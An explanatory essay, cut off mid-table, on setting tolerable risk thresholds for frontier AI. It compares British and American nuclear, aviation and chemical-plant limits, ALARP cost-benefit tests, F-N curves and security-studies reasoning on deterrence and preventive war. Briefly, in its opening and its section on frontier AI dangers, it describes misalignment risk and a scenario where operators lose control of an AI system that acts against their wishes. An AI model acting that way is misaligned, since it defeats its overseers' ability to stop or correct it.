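# Defining Tolerable Risk Thresholds for Advanced AI Deployment

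## What does it mean to call a risk tolerable?

A tolerable risk threshold is a limit on how much risk of harm a society will live with in return for a benefit. Safety regulators use such limits for nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Governments and AI companies have begun to look for similar limits for the most capable AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable.

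Companies face this question whenever they decide whether to release a model. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model using its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend) as "low rather than very low" in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents, and released the model with the higher rating. The company had raised its general rating in August, when it did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

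Any company that releases such a model accepts some added chance of serious harm, even if it has never estimated that chance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a release that brings a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. When a company rates a risk only in words, outsiders have to guess how large it is. The summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, first rated the alignment risk "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match the body of the report, but readers cannot tell from the words alone how large that correction was.

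### Hazard, threat, risk and threshold

A **hazard** is a source of possible harm. In a rented flat with a gas boiler, the gas is a hazard because it can explode, and because a badly burning boiler can fill a room with carbon monoxide. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a hazard as the potential for harm that arises from an intrinsic property of something, so the gas is a hazard even while the boiler works perfectly. With a store of flammable material, the hazard could be either the substance or its storage. HSE prefers to call the storage the hazard because people can do something about it, such as keeping less of the material.

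A **threat** is a possible harm from an actor who has both the capability and the intent to cause it. A former tenant with a grudge poses a threat if he is able to loosen the gas pipe and intends to do so. A landlord who skips the yearly safety check to save money may well kill someone, but he does not pose a threat in this sense because he does not intend the harm. The difference affects how regulators work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees both safety and security at British nuclear sites, but in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) it keeps security out of its risk framework. ONR's reason is that an "intelligent adversary" acts to a plan, which does not lend itself to numerical estimates as many safety problems do.

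**Risk** is the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. HSE's earlier guide, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), separates three components: a probability, the event to which it attaches, and how bad the consequences are. A statement of risk that omits one of these means little, since a one-in-a-thousand risk from a boiler could refer to a cold shower or to a death. Other sources define risk differently. ONR defines it as the chance of harm alone. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) rejects the ISO definition for one from safety engineering, the probability and severity of harm to people. A limit on harm needs this narrower definition. Benefits matter a great deal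 later, when someone has to decide how high the limit should be.

HSE put the British public's yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning at 1 in 1,510,000 for the five years to 1999, or about 38 deaths a year in a population of about 57 million. This average includes people with no gas supply, and a tenant with a neglected boiler faces a much higher risk.

The **residual risk** is the risk that remains after the landlord has fitted an alarm and had the boiler serviced. These safeguards lower the risk but don't remove the hazard. Anthropic likewise released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Both have the same underlying capabilities, but the residual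 risk depends on the safeguards and on who has access, so anyone setting a limit would have to judge the two releases separately.

A **risk threshold**, finally, is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. For the flat, it might be that no tenant should face more than a given chance per year of dying from the gas supply. For an AI system, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold of this form: the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A threshold can also consist of several such pairs, with a lower permitted likelihood for each worse outcome. It can even be in words ("only proceed if risk is deemed low"), though Koessler and colleagues think regulators very rarely set one that way. Because nobody can measure the risk directly, people compare the threshold with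 an estimate, and a poor estimate makes the comparison unreliable. Crossing the threshold must also lead to action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, includes in its definition that exceeding the limit triggers specific action.

### The three bands

The word "tolerable" entered British regulation through a planning dispute. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from such plants. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to form one. Many experts held that the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. HSE published the guidelines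 in 1988, revised them in 1992, and in 2001 extended the approach, which it still uses, to everything it regulates.

The scheme sorts risks into three bands, which HSE draws as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top.

| Band | What it means | The gas boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | No ordinary benefit justifies the risk. The activity must stop or become safer. | The flue leaks into a bedroom. |
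| Tolerable | People live with the risk for a benefit, provided those responsible control it and reduce it where practicable. | The boiler is old but sound, and a newer type would be safer. |
| Broadly acceptable | The risk is so low that the regulator does not normally ask for more. | The boiler is modern and an engineer checks it every year. |

HSE uses different reasoning for different bands. At the top, it starts from equity: every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, so a large benefit to other people cannot justify an exception. Low rent does not make the tenant's leaking flue tolerable either. Lower down, HSE compares the cost of a further precaution with the safety it adds, weighted in favour of safety, under a duty known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Neither approach seems to work alone. Pure cost-benefit reasoning sets no limit on the risk that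 one person may have to bear, and HSE thinks a pure rights approach tends to push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. HSE also gives a yearly probability of death for each of the two boundaries, as a guideline.

In practice, the boundaries between the bands are less strict than they look in the triangle. ONR says that a plant should not operate in the top band unless there is no alternative, but accepts that shutting down some sites, such as stores that contain a large hazard, does not reduce the risk. For those sites, it asks for a plan to bring the risk down as fast as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom band, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions still applies, but inspectors spend less time on the case. ONR says explicitly that the bands are a policy for directing its own attention and that no law requires a risk to be "tolerable".

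Averages can also hide groups who face a higher risk. The British figure for gas deaths falls in the broadly acceptable band, but HSE continued to take enforcement action against landlords who skipped simple checks to save money, because this put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE adds that the boundaries between bands change with time and place, and that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace.

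### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

HSE insists that tolerating a risk is different from accepting it, which means taking it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it to gain a benefit, believing that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible.

A tenant who accepts the risk of a gas boiler stops thinking about it, while one who tolerates the risk does so for the heat, and expects a safety certificate each year and a safer boiler once the landlord can afford one. A risk can stop being tolerable without growing. If the building switches to electric heating but the landlord leaves the old gas supply connected, the chance of an explosion may be the same or even lower, but nobody benefits from the gas any more, so there is no longer a reason to tolerate the risk. New knowledge can have the same effect, for instance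 if engineers find a fault in that type of boiler, or if a cheap new valve would remove most of the danger.

A society can also tolerate a risk without everyone's agreement. The neighbour upstairs, who heats with electricity, bears part of the explosion risk but gets none of the heat. HSE acknowledges that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it themselves. It holds that those who bear the risk should make the final judgement, with advice from experts.

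Writers on AI mostly do not distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable". Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as the line between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risks, and Koessler and colleagues ask what level of risk is acceptable. HSE would probably say "tolerable" in both cases. The difference matters because calling a risk "acceptable" leaves out the conditions for tolerating it. For an AI model, those conditions would be that someone had identified the benefit, had grounds for confidence in the safeguards, and would review the decision as evidence came in. Some of this already happens. One of Anthropic's risk reports includes an overall "risk-benefit determination", and the change of rating in August 2026 is an example of review. But review protects people only if some finding would have stopped the release, and it is hard to know what that finding is unless someone has set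 a limit beforehand.

### Risk appetite and red lines

Companies often use the term **risk appetite** for the amount of business risk they are willing to take, such as lost money, lawsuits and damage to their reputation. A landlord with ten flats may decide that he can accept an occasional fine and one empty flat a year. It is reasonable for him to work this out, but it has no bearing on how much danger his tenants should live with. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related technique, risk bearing capacity, which sets the limit at what an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that measure, a landlord with good insurance could run more dangerous boilers than one without any, because insurance would cover some of his losses.

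The same gap exists for AI developers. Much of the damage from a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would fall on people who had never dealt with the company, and the company's accounts might show little of it. A company can also face a risk that society doesn't, as when it holds back a harmless product because it might embarrass the company. A tolerable risk threshold concerns harm to people and to society, regardless of who pays for it.

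A **red line** rules out an outcome or a behaviour whatever the benefit. One example is a rule that no landlord may disable a carbon monoxide alarm. The rule applies without anyone calculating the probability of a death, and offering cheaper rent does not justify an exception. No ordinary benefit justifies a risk in the intolerable band either, but reducing the risk can move it into a lower band, as when a landlord repairs a boiler's faulty flue. A landlord who disables the alarm breaks the rule even if the boiler is in perfect order.

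A limit on tolerable risk sometimes works much like a red line, because it permits no likelihood of the harm. HSE notes that some people regard certain hazards as morally unacceptable at any level, and says itself that society may refuse a risk because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Whether some of the harms that people fear from AI should be treated this way is a hard question that a scale of likelihood and severity does not settle.

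### The dangers of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators are mainly concerned with three kinds of danger. People may misuse a model, for example to break into computer networks or to develop a biological weapon. A model may cause an accident by failing to work as its developer or user intended, as when it gives false information that someone relies on. Or operators may lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues instead group loss of control with accidents under "malfunctions", and add a category of systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, which build up across society and are difficult to trace to the release of one model.

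HSE could calculate the risk from a gas boiler, which does one job, using years of recorded deaths. A frontier model has many uses and many users, some of whom mean harm, and there are no past cases of the worst outcomes to count. Can anyone specify the likelihood and severity of harm from such systems that a society would be right to tolerate, and then tell whether a particular model stays within that limit?

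## How have safety regulators put numbers on tolerable risk?

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made one of the first attempts to quantify tolerable risk, using accident statistics. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of the technologies it already used. If so, tolerable risk could be inferred from existing death rates without asking people how much risk they would accept. For example, Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a criterion for nuclear power.

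### Inferring a limit from what people already accept

Starr used a method known as revealed preferences to estimate the risks and monetary value of activities such as mining, driving and flying. He found that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

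Starr attached caveats to these results, but other writers often left them out. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated Starr's calculations with his own data and got different answers. The third-power rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the basic pay a miner would earn even in a perfectly safe mine, risk rose in simple proportion to the remaining wage. For other activities, risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit if people chose the risk, and about the sixth power if they did not. The two new curves crossed, so there was no constant factor of 1,000 between them.

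The data were also sparse. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, so moving one changes the whole curve. He placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how far national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the industry's output, though they did not claim that their method was the right one.

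People may also put up with a risk without having judged it worthwhile. Starr noted that Americans drove more as driving became safer, and thought the level where the risk settled probably showed what society accepted. But disposable income roughly quadrupled over the same period, as Otway and Cohen point out, so many people may have driven more simply because they could now afford a car.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought existing risks were too high, which is a serious problem for a method that treats existing risks as accepted. They saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did, but they would accept more risk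 from more beneficial activities. Starr seems to have been right that people will tolerate more risk for more benefit, but regulators cannot work out how much more from death statistics.

The 76 people Fischhoff's group surveyed all belonged to one organisation, so their answers could not set a national limit either. The answers did show that people care about more than the number of deaths. The survey covered nine characteristics of each risk, and the responses reflected two broad dimensions, dread and uncertainty. Almost forty years later, a diverse group of US residents ranked the risks in practically the same order.

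### Limits on the risk to one person

Regulators eventually chose limits themselves and defended them in public. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published general British figures in 2001. Koessler and colleagues report the same two figures for the public from British nuclear guidance, and take the aviation limit from a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the American nuclear figures in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), its history of the policy it adopted in 1986.

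| Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Death of a British worker. A higher risk is intolerable. |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of a member of the British public on whom others impose the risk. A higher risk is intolerable. |
| 1 in 1 million a year | Death of a British worker or member of the public. A lower risk is broadly acceptable. |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Failure conditions that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely (US). |
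| 5 in 10 million per plant-year | Early death, from a reactor accident, of an average person within a mile of the plant (US). |
| 2 in 1 million per plant-year | Later death from cancer of an average person within ten miles of the plant (US). |

HSE first proposed the limit for workers in its nuclear guidance, as the highest risk that a large group could just tolerate for much of a working life. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because the public bears the risk "in the wider interest of society". For the lowest figure, HSE compared the risk with a person's overall chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. A risk of one in a million adds a ten-thousandth to that. Road accidents in Britain at the time killed about 1 in 16,800 people a year, a risk between the two limits for the public, and lightning killed about 1 in 18.7 million.

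HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. Public concern also tends to force action well before a risk nears the limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though the past death rate was low.

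The figures also have less legal force than they may seem to. HSE's are only guidelines, and ONR says its numerical targets for accidents are not legal limits and operators need not use them. ONR derived its targets from arguments at public inquiries and from policy statements on acceptable levels of risk. Companies nevertheless widely use HSE's figures as their own criteria, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how they do so.

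The aviation limit is much smaller than the others, but it is measured per flight hour. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year and only just met the limit would have such a failure about once a century. A passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million from these failures, even if each one killed everybody on board. That is a tenth of the risk HSE calls broadly acceptable, whereas comparing the two figures without converting the units would give a thousandth. Measuring risk per flight hour suits a manufacturer, who does not know who will be on board. But the manufacturer cannot fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so it has to use analysis to show that the aircraft meets the limit.

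### The American safety goals

In the first decades of nuclear regulation, American regulators did not put a number on tolerable risk. Instead, they imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them and required several independent layers of protection. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history, nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that NRC state more clearly how safe was safe enough. An advisory committee of reactor experts drafted trial goals in 1980, and NRC tested a revised version for two years before adopting a final policy in 1986.

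The policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should bring no significant additional risk to the life and health of individuals. Its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. NRC expressed these goals numerically as ratios. The risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

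An industry method that NRC endorsed in 2020 turns these ratios into the two figures in the table. Dividing the figures by 0.1% gives the average American's implied annual risk of death, about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer. A ratio lets the public compare the new risk with familiar ones, but the limit would rise if American life became more dangerous for other reasons. NRC judged 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but did not claim that it marks the exact point at which a risk becomes significant.

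Engineers cannot easily check the design of a pump against a limit on cancers within ten miles of the plant, so NRC came to use two intermediate limits for existing plants. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can leave should happen less than once in 100,000 years. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met the first limit would have about one core damage accident per century. To meet the second limit as well, at least nine in ten of those accidents would have to end without a large early release. NRC's staff estimated from existing risk studies that a plant within the second limit would also meet the goal for early deaths.

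NRC's safety goals set no number for some important harms. They do not cover contaminated land, although NRC's staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that it can be a major consequence of an accident. In 2000 the staff advised against a separate goal for contamination because methods for predicting it were too weak. An earlier version of the policy left out sabotage because NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. NRC never meant the goals to replace its ordinary rules or to decide on their own whether a plant gets a licence. It has not changed the policy statement since 1986.

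### What a further precaution is worth

In Britain, a risk below the upper limit but in the middle band must still be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites. A 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, defined "reasonably practicable". Under that judgment, which the association of British pipeline operators quotes in its guidance (UKOPA, 2019), the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion" between them. The owner bears the burden of proof, and these sacrifices count for less as the risk grows.

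UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views, expresses the test as a formula. A company may leave out a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

where the factor is greater than 1 and depends on, among other things, how large the risk is.

Using the formula requires a price for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of new roads. It reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, and HSE stresses that it is not the value of anybody's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death on average. HSE thinks a higher figure is right for risks that people are especially averse to. The £1 million is also out of date, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*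 (2026) has a new value and new examples.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 workers and destroy £12 million of equipment. A new shut-off valve would cost £60,000, last 25 years and halve the chance of an explosion. The calculation below leaves out the adjustments that economists make for costs and benefits in later years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
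|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 20 × 1/20,000 | 0.001 |
| Deaths prevented in 25 years | 0.001 × 25 | 0.025 |
| Value of the safety benefit | 0.025 × £1 million | £25,000 |
| Damage to equipment avoided | £12 million × 1/20,000 × 25 | £15,000 |
| Net cost of the valve | £60,000 − £15,000 | £45,000 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | £45,000 ÷ £25,000 | 1.8 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would not buy the valve, because it costs almost twice what it is worth. Under ALARP, the company must fit the valve if the disproportion factor is 3, but need not if it is 1.5. HSE sets no fixed factor, and its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the disproportion to be gross in every case without defining "gross".

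The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If the explosion would kill 10 workers instead of 20, the ratio doubles to 3.6, and the company could decline to install the valve even with a factor of 3. Companies often know little about how often an accident would happen or how many people it would kill, so HSE expects them to test how much the result changes with the assumptions, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not worth its cost.

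HSE has rules to stop companies from inflating the cost of a safety measure. Companies cannot count the price of a luxury version when a standard one would work, and they cannot argue that they are too poor to pay, since a struggling company would then owe its workers less protection than a rich one. HSE also treats the calculation as only one consideration in a decision. For everyday hazards, it mostly asks whether the company follows established good practice, assuming that someone weighed cost against risk when the practice was adopted. It cannot do this for a new technology that has no established practice yet.

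### Accidents that kill many people at once

The valve calculation counts one explosion that kills 20 people the same as 20 accidents that kill one person each. A limit on individual risk also leaves out the size of an accident, since a neighbour's chance of death is the same whether he would die alone or with 5,000 others. Regulators who think size matters need a measure of societal risk, and the usual one is the F-N curve, which shows the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people.

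A site might have three possible accidents: one that would kill 5 people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000; one that would kill 50, with a chance of 1 in 10,000; and one that would kill 200, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The curve's height at 50 deaths is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people, so an analyst adds the chances of the two larger accidents and gets about 1 in 9,100. Repeating this for every number of deaths produces a curve that falls from left to right. The analyst plots it on scales where each step is a factor of ten and compares it with a line that marks the limit.

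HSE fixes one point on that line. For a single major industrial site, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary site is within this limit. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion, but warns that it may not be valid for very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

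To get from one point to a whole line, someone has to choose a slope. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare, and the limit would be 1 in 500,000. In general the line is

F = C ÷ N<sup>a</sup>

where C sets its height and a steeper line has a larger *a*. When *a* is 1, accidents that kill between 50 and 500 people may cause about 0.023 deaths a year on average, and so may accidents that kill between 500 and 5,000. When *a* is 2, the allowance is about 0.018 deaths a year for the smaller accidents and only 0.0018 for the larger ones. A regulator who chooses the steeper line is saying that a death in a great disaster matters more than a death in a small one. An extension of the line as far as human extinction would rest entirely on this choice,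 since the evidence from Canvey Island has nothing to do with harm on that scale.

In 1980, the American advisory committee proposed giving large accidents a small extra weight. It gave early deaths in these accidents a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2, which, applied as a power, makes an accident with 100 deaths count as about 250. The NRC's final policy had no such weighting. Its two numerical goals protect an average person near the plant and do not depend on how many people live there, so the NRC relies on other rules to keep reactors away from cities.

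Some economists argue that governments overreact to rare but dramatic dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about driving, diet and smoking, even though most early deaths do not come from disasters. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) examines this charge. If money is limited, a steep line could lead to more deaths overall. But disasters also do harm that death counts leave out. The NRC noted in 1986 that a severe accident could force people from their homes, contaminate property and erode public confidence in nuclear power. That seems a good reason to treat large accidents differently, but counting these harms separately would be clearer than hiding them in the slope of a line.

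### At least as safe as before

French railways use a rule that avoids choosing an absolute number, called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. "Overall" means one danger may grow if others shrink by more. Suppose a city replaces its metro drivers with automatic control. If expected deaths per decade fall from three to one in collisions but rise from one to two at the doors, the total falls from four to three and the new system passes.

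British law has a similar principle. When regulators replace older safety legislation, the new rules must improve or at least maintain standards, and HSE applies the same idea across its work. NRC similarly compares nuclear power with other sources of electricity, though these are rival technologies rather than predecessors. The 1980 proposal quantified this comparison. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. The committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

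These rules are easy to explain, and they prevent a new technology from making matters worse. But they have the same weakness as Starr's method, since people may never have accepted the old level of risk. They also need an existing system to compare with. The comparison works for a driverless metro because it does the same job for the same passengers and replaces the old trains. If the old system stays in use, or the new one does things that nobody could do before, the comparison covers only part of the risk.

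### What made the numbers usable

Each of these limits applies to an activity with clear boundaries. HSE defines a single major industrial activity as, for example, all the units that one company controls at one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Without such a boundary, a company could split one large risk into several small ones that each fall under the limit. A technology with many uses is much harder to bound, and Koessler and colleagues list AI's general-purpose nature among the arguments against setting risk thresholds for it.

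Regulators also had a record of failures to work from. Engineers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident before many had happened, partly because they knew how often valves, pumps and other components failed. HSE concedes that some of these estimates are little more than complicated sets of expert judgements, with large margins of error. Where the evidence is even weaker, HSE does not insist on a probability of death. For many chemicals that cause cancer or asthma, nobody knows how the risk changes with the dose, so HSE limits their concentration in the air that workers breathe. It treats the strictest legal maximum as the edge of the intolerable band, even though it cannot say how many deaths that concentration would cause.

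Regulators also have to specify who is at risk. NRC considers the risk of early death for people within one mile of a plant and the risk of cancer for people within ten miles, because most of the harm from an accident would fall there. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst calculates the risk as if someone did. HSE can likewise count both the workers on a site and nearby residents, and separate people who chose the risk from those who did not.

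Finally, reactors need a licence. The NRC and ONR can examine an operator's risk estimate, challenge its assumptions and refuse permission if the answers are inadequate. This power matters more when the estimates are uncertain, because the operator has an interest in the lower ones. Without a regulator that has this power, a company whose own estimate exceeds the limit can revise the estimate or the limit and continue.

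## How does security studies separate threats to remove from threats to live with?

The risk limits for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants mostly concern accidents. Governments also face threats from hostile states and armed groups, and they live with most of them. The United States spent decades within range of Soviet nuclear missiles without attacking the Soviet Union, yet in 2003 it invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Security studies, the branch of political science that studies these threats, has no agreed figure for how much threat a country should tolerate. Its scholars have worked mainly on the questions a government should answer before deciding whether to remove a threat or live with it.

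### Security comes in degrees

In the early Cold War, American politicians could defend almost any policy by saying that national security required it. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, objected that the phrase meant little unless speakers specified how much security they wanted and how they meant to get it. He described security as the absence of threats to "acquired values", which are things a nation already has and wants to keep, such as its independence, territory or wealth. A nation can have more or less security, as it can money.

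Wolfers gave two reasons for not seeking as much security as possible. First, more security means giving up something else, such as welfare spending or the time of young people who serve in the army, and at some point the gain no longer makes up for the sacrifice. Second, heavy arming can backfire, because other countries cannot easily tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and may arm in response, which wipes out the gain. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Wolfers thought decision makers have to look for the line between too little and too much effort afresh in each case.

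Baldwin (1997) argues in *The concept of security* that complete security is unattainable, so nobody can avoid asking how much is enough. Some people have denied that security has degrees, including the American general Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin quotes as saying, "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all."

Baldwin rewrote the definition of security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". This covers dangers without an enemy, such as earthquakes. He counts a building code as improving security because it makes damage less likely, even though it doesn't make earthquakes rarer. His definition is also close to the regulators' idea of risk, since both depend on a probability and on what people stand to lose.

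He then listed seven things that a security policy may need to specify. The answers below are for an imaginary country with a hostile neighbour.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Security for whom? | Everyone in the country, including the border provinces. |
| For which values? | Lives and territory, but not investments abroad. |
| How much? | The chance of an invasion should stay below 1%. |
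| From what threats? | An attack by the neighbour's army. |
| By what means? | Border defences and an alliance. |
| At what cost? | 3% of national income and a year of military service for the young. |
| In what period? | The next ten years. |

Baldwin thinks a useful discussion needs at least the first four answers, and a comparison of policies needs all seven. The time period alone can change which policy is best. In his example, a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a household from its neighbours in the short run, but befriending them may work better in the long run.

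Governments rarely give an answer as exact as the 1% in the table. Anyone defending that figure would have to explain why the country should not pay for a lower one, which depends on what security is worth compared with other things.

### What security is worth

Baldwin compares three approaches to this question. The "prime value" approach puts security before everything else because people cannot enjoy freedom or prosperity without it. Baldwin replies that the same is true of air, water and food, and that people have never behaved as if security came first, since even prehistoric people who sheltered in caves went out to look for food.

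The "core value" approach treats security as one of a few values that outrank the rest. Baldwin thinks this only reduces the problem, because someone still has to justify which values belong in the core, and if core values always came first, a government could never justify spending anything on the others. He also rejects the idea of interests that a nation pursues regardless of cost, because "costs always matter" to a rational policy maker.

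He prefers the "marginal value" approach, in which the value of a little more security depends on how much a country already has. A glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. A government should therefore keep spending on security only while the next million pounds does more good there than elsewhere.

This is close to how HSE decides whether a chemical plant needs another valve, but HSE also has an intolerable band. Baldwin notes that people need some minimum of security to live, but otherwise offers no equivalent. Under his approach, a government could leave a border province almost undefended if defending it cost too much. Marginal reasoning also works best for small changes, so it is harder to apply when a country might lose everything at once.

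### Capability and intent

An actor poses a threat only if it has both the capability and the intent to do harm. In 1952 the United States could easily have overrun Canada, but Wolfers thought Canadian policy makers probably saw no danger of it.

Wolfers imagined nations on a scale of "attack propensity". At one end are those that will attack whenever they expect to succeed, and only strength can stop them. At the other are nations that would not attack however good the opportunity, and a country that arms against them may turn them into enemies. Wolfers thought most serious opponents were in between, though nearer to the dangerous end. Against them he recommended building enough strength to resist while also removing their reasons to attack, for instance by meeting their legitimate demands. He admitted that these policies can interfere with each other, and that nobody can know for certain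 where an opponent is on the scale.

Analysts can misjudge both capability and intent. In February 2003, the director of the FBI told a Senate committee that al-Qaeda had "the ability and the intent" to cause significant casualties in the United States with little warning. Two years later, the FBI and other agencies secretly reported that they had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the country (Mueller and Stewart, 2010, *Hardly Existential*).

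Deterrence can let a country live with a hostile state's enormous military capability by changing that state's intent to use it. It works by convincing the opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Suppose a government values a conquest at 10 and would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons. Even a 2% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 20, twice the value of the conquest. The government's weapons are as destructive as before, but it has no good reason to use them.

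Deterrence can make a threat tolerable only if the opponent wants to survive and believes the victim would strike back, and if the victim can tell who attacked. It does not prevent an accidental launch. A government that relies on deterrence has to keep checking that these conditions hold, much as HSE expects people to keep a tolerated risk under review.

### When a growing threat becomes intolerable

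A state may trust deterrence less when its rival is growing stronger. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power. The state chooses war now because it fears a war on worse terms later. A state that pre-empts, by contrast, does not want a war but strikes first because it expects an imminent attack.

Wolfers could find no case of a country starting a preventive war on grounds of security, except possibly Hitler's Germany, but Levy says that historians have found preventive reasoning behind many wars over nearly three thousand years. They disagree partly about what counts as a preventive war, and Levy himself cannot think of a war for which fear of a rising rival was a sufficient cause.

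The two states fail to strike a bargain instead because a rising state cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. An example with invented numbers shows how it can lead to war.

A declining state and its rival dispute a territory that yields 100 per decade, and they care about the next two decades. If they fight now, the declining state has an 80% chance of winning and keeping the territory for both decades, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole yield of 100 in the first decade. In the second decade, the rival will want at least what it could expect to get by fighting.

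| | Smaller shift in power | Larger shift in power |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning a war in the second decade | 50% | 30% |
| What the rival could expect from that war | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 |
| Most the declining state can get in the second decade | 60 | 40 |
| Most it can get in both decades by waiting | 160 | 140 |
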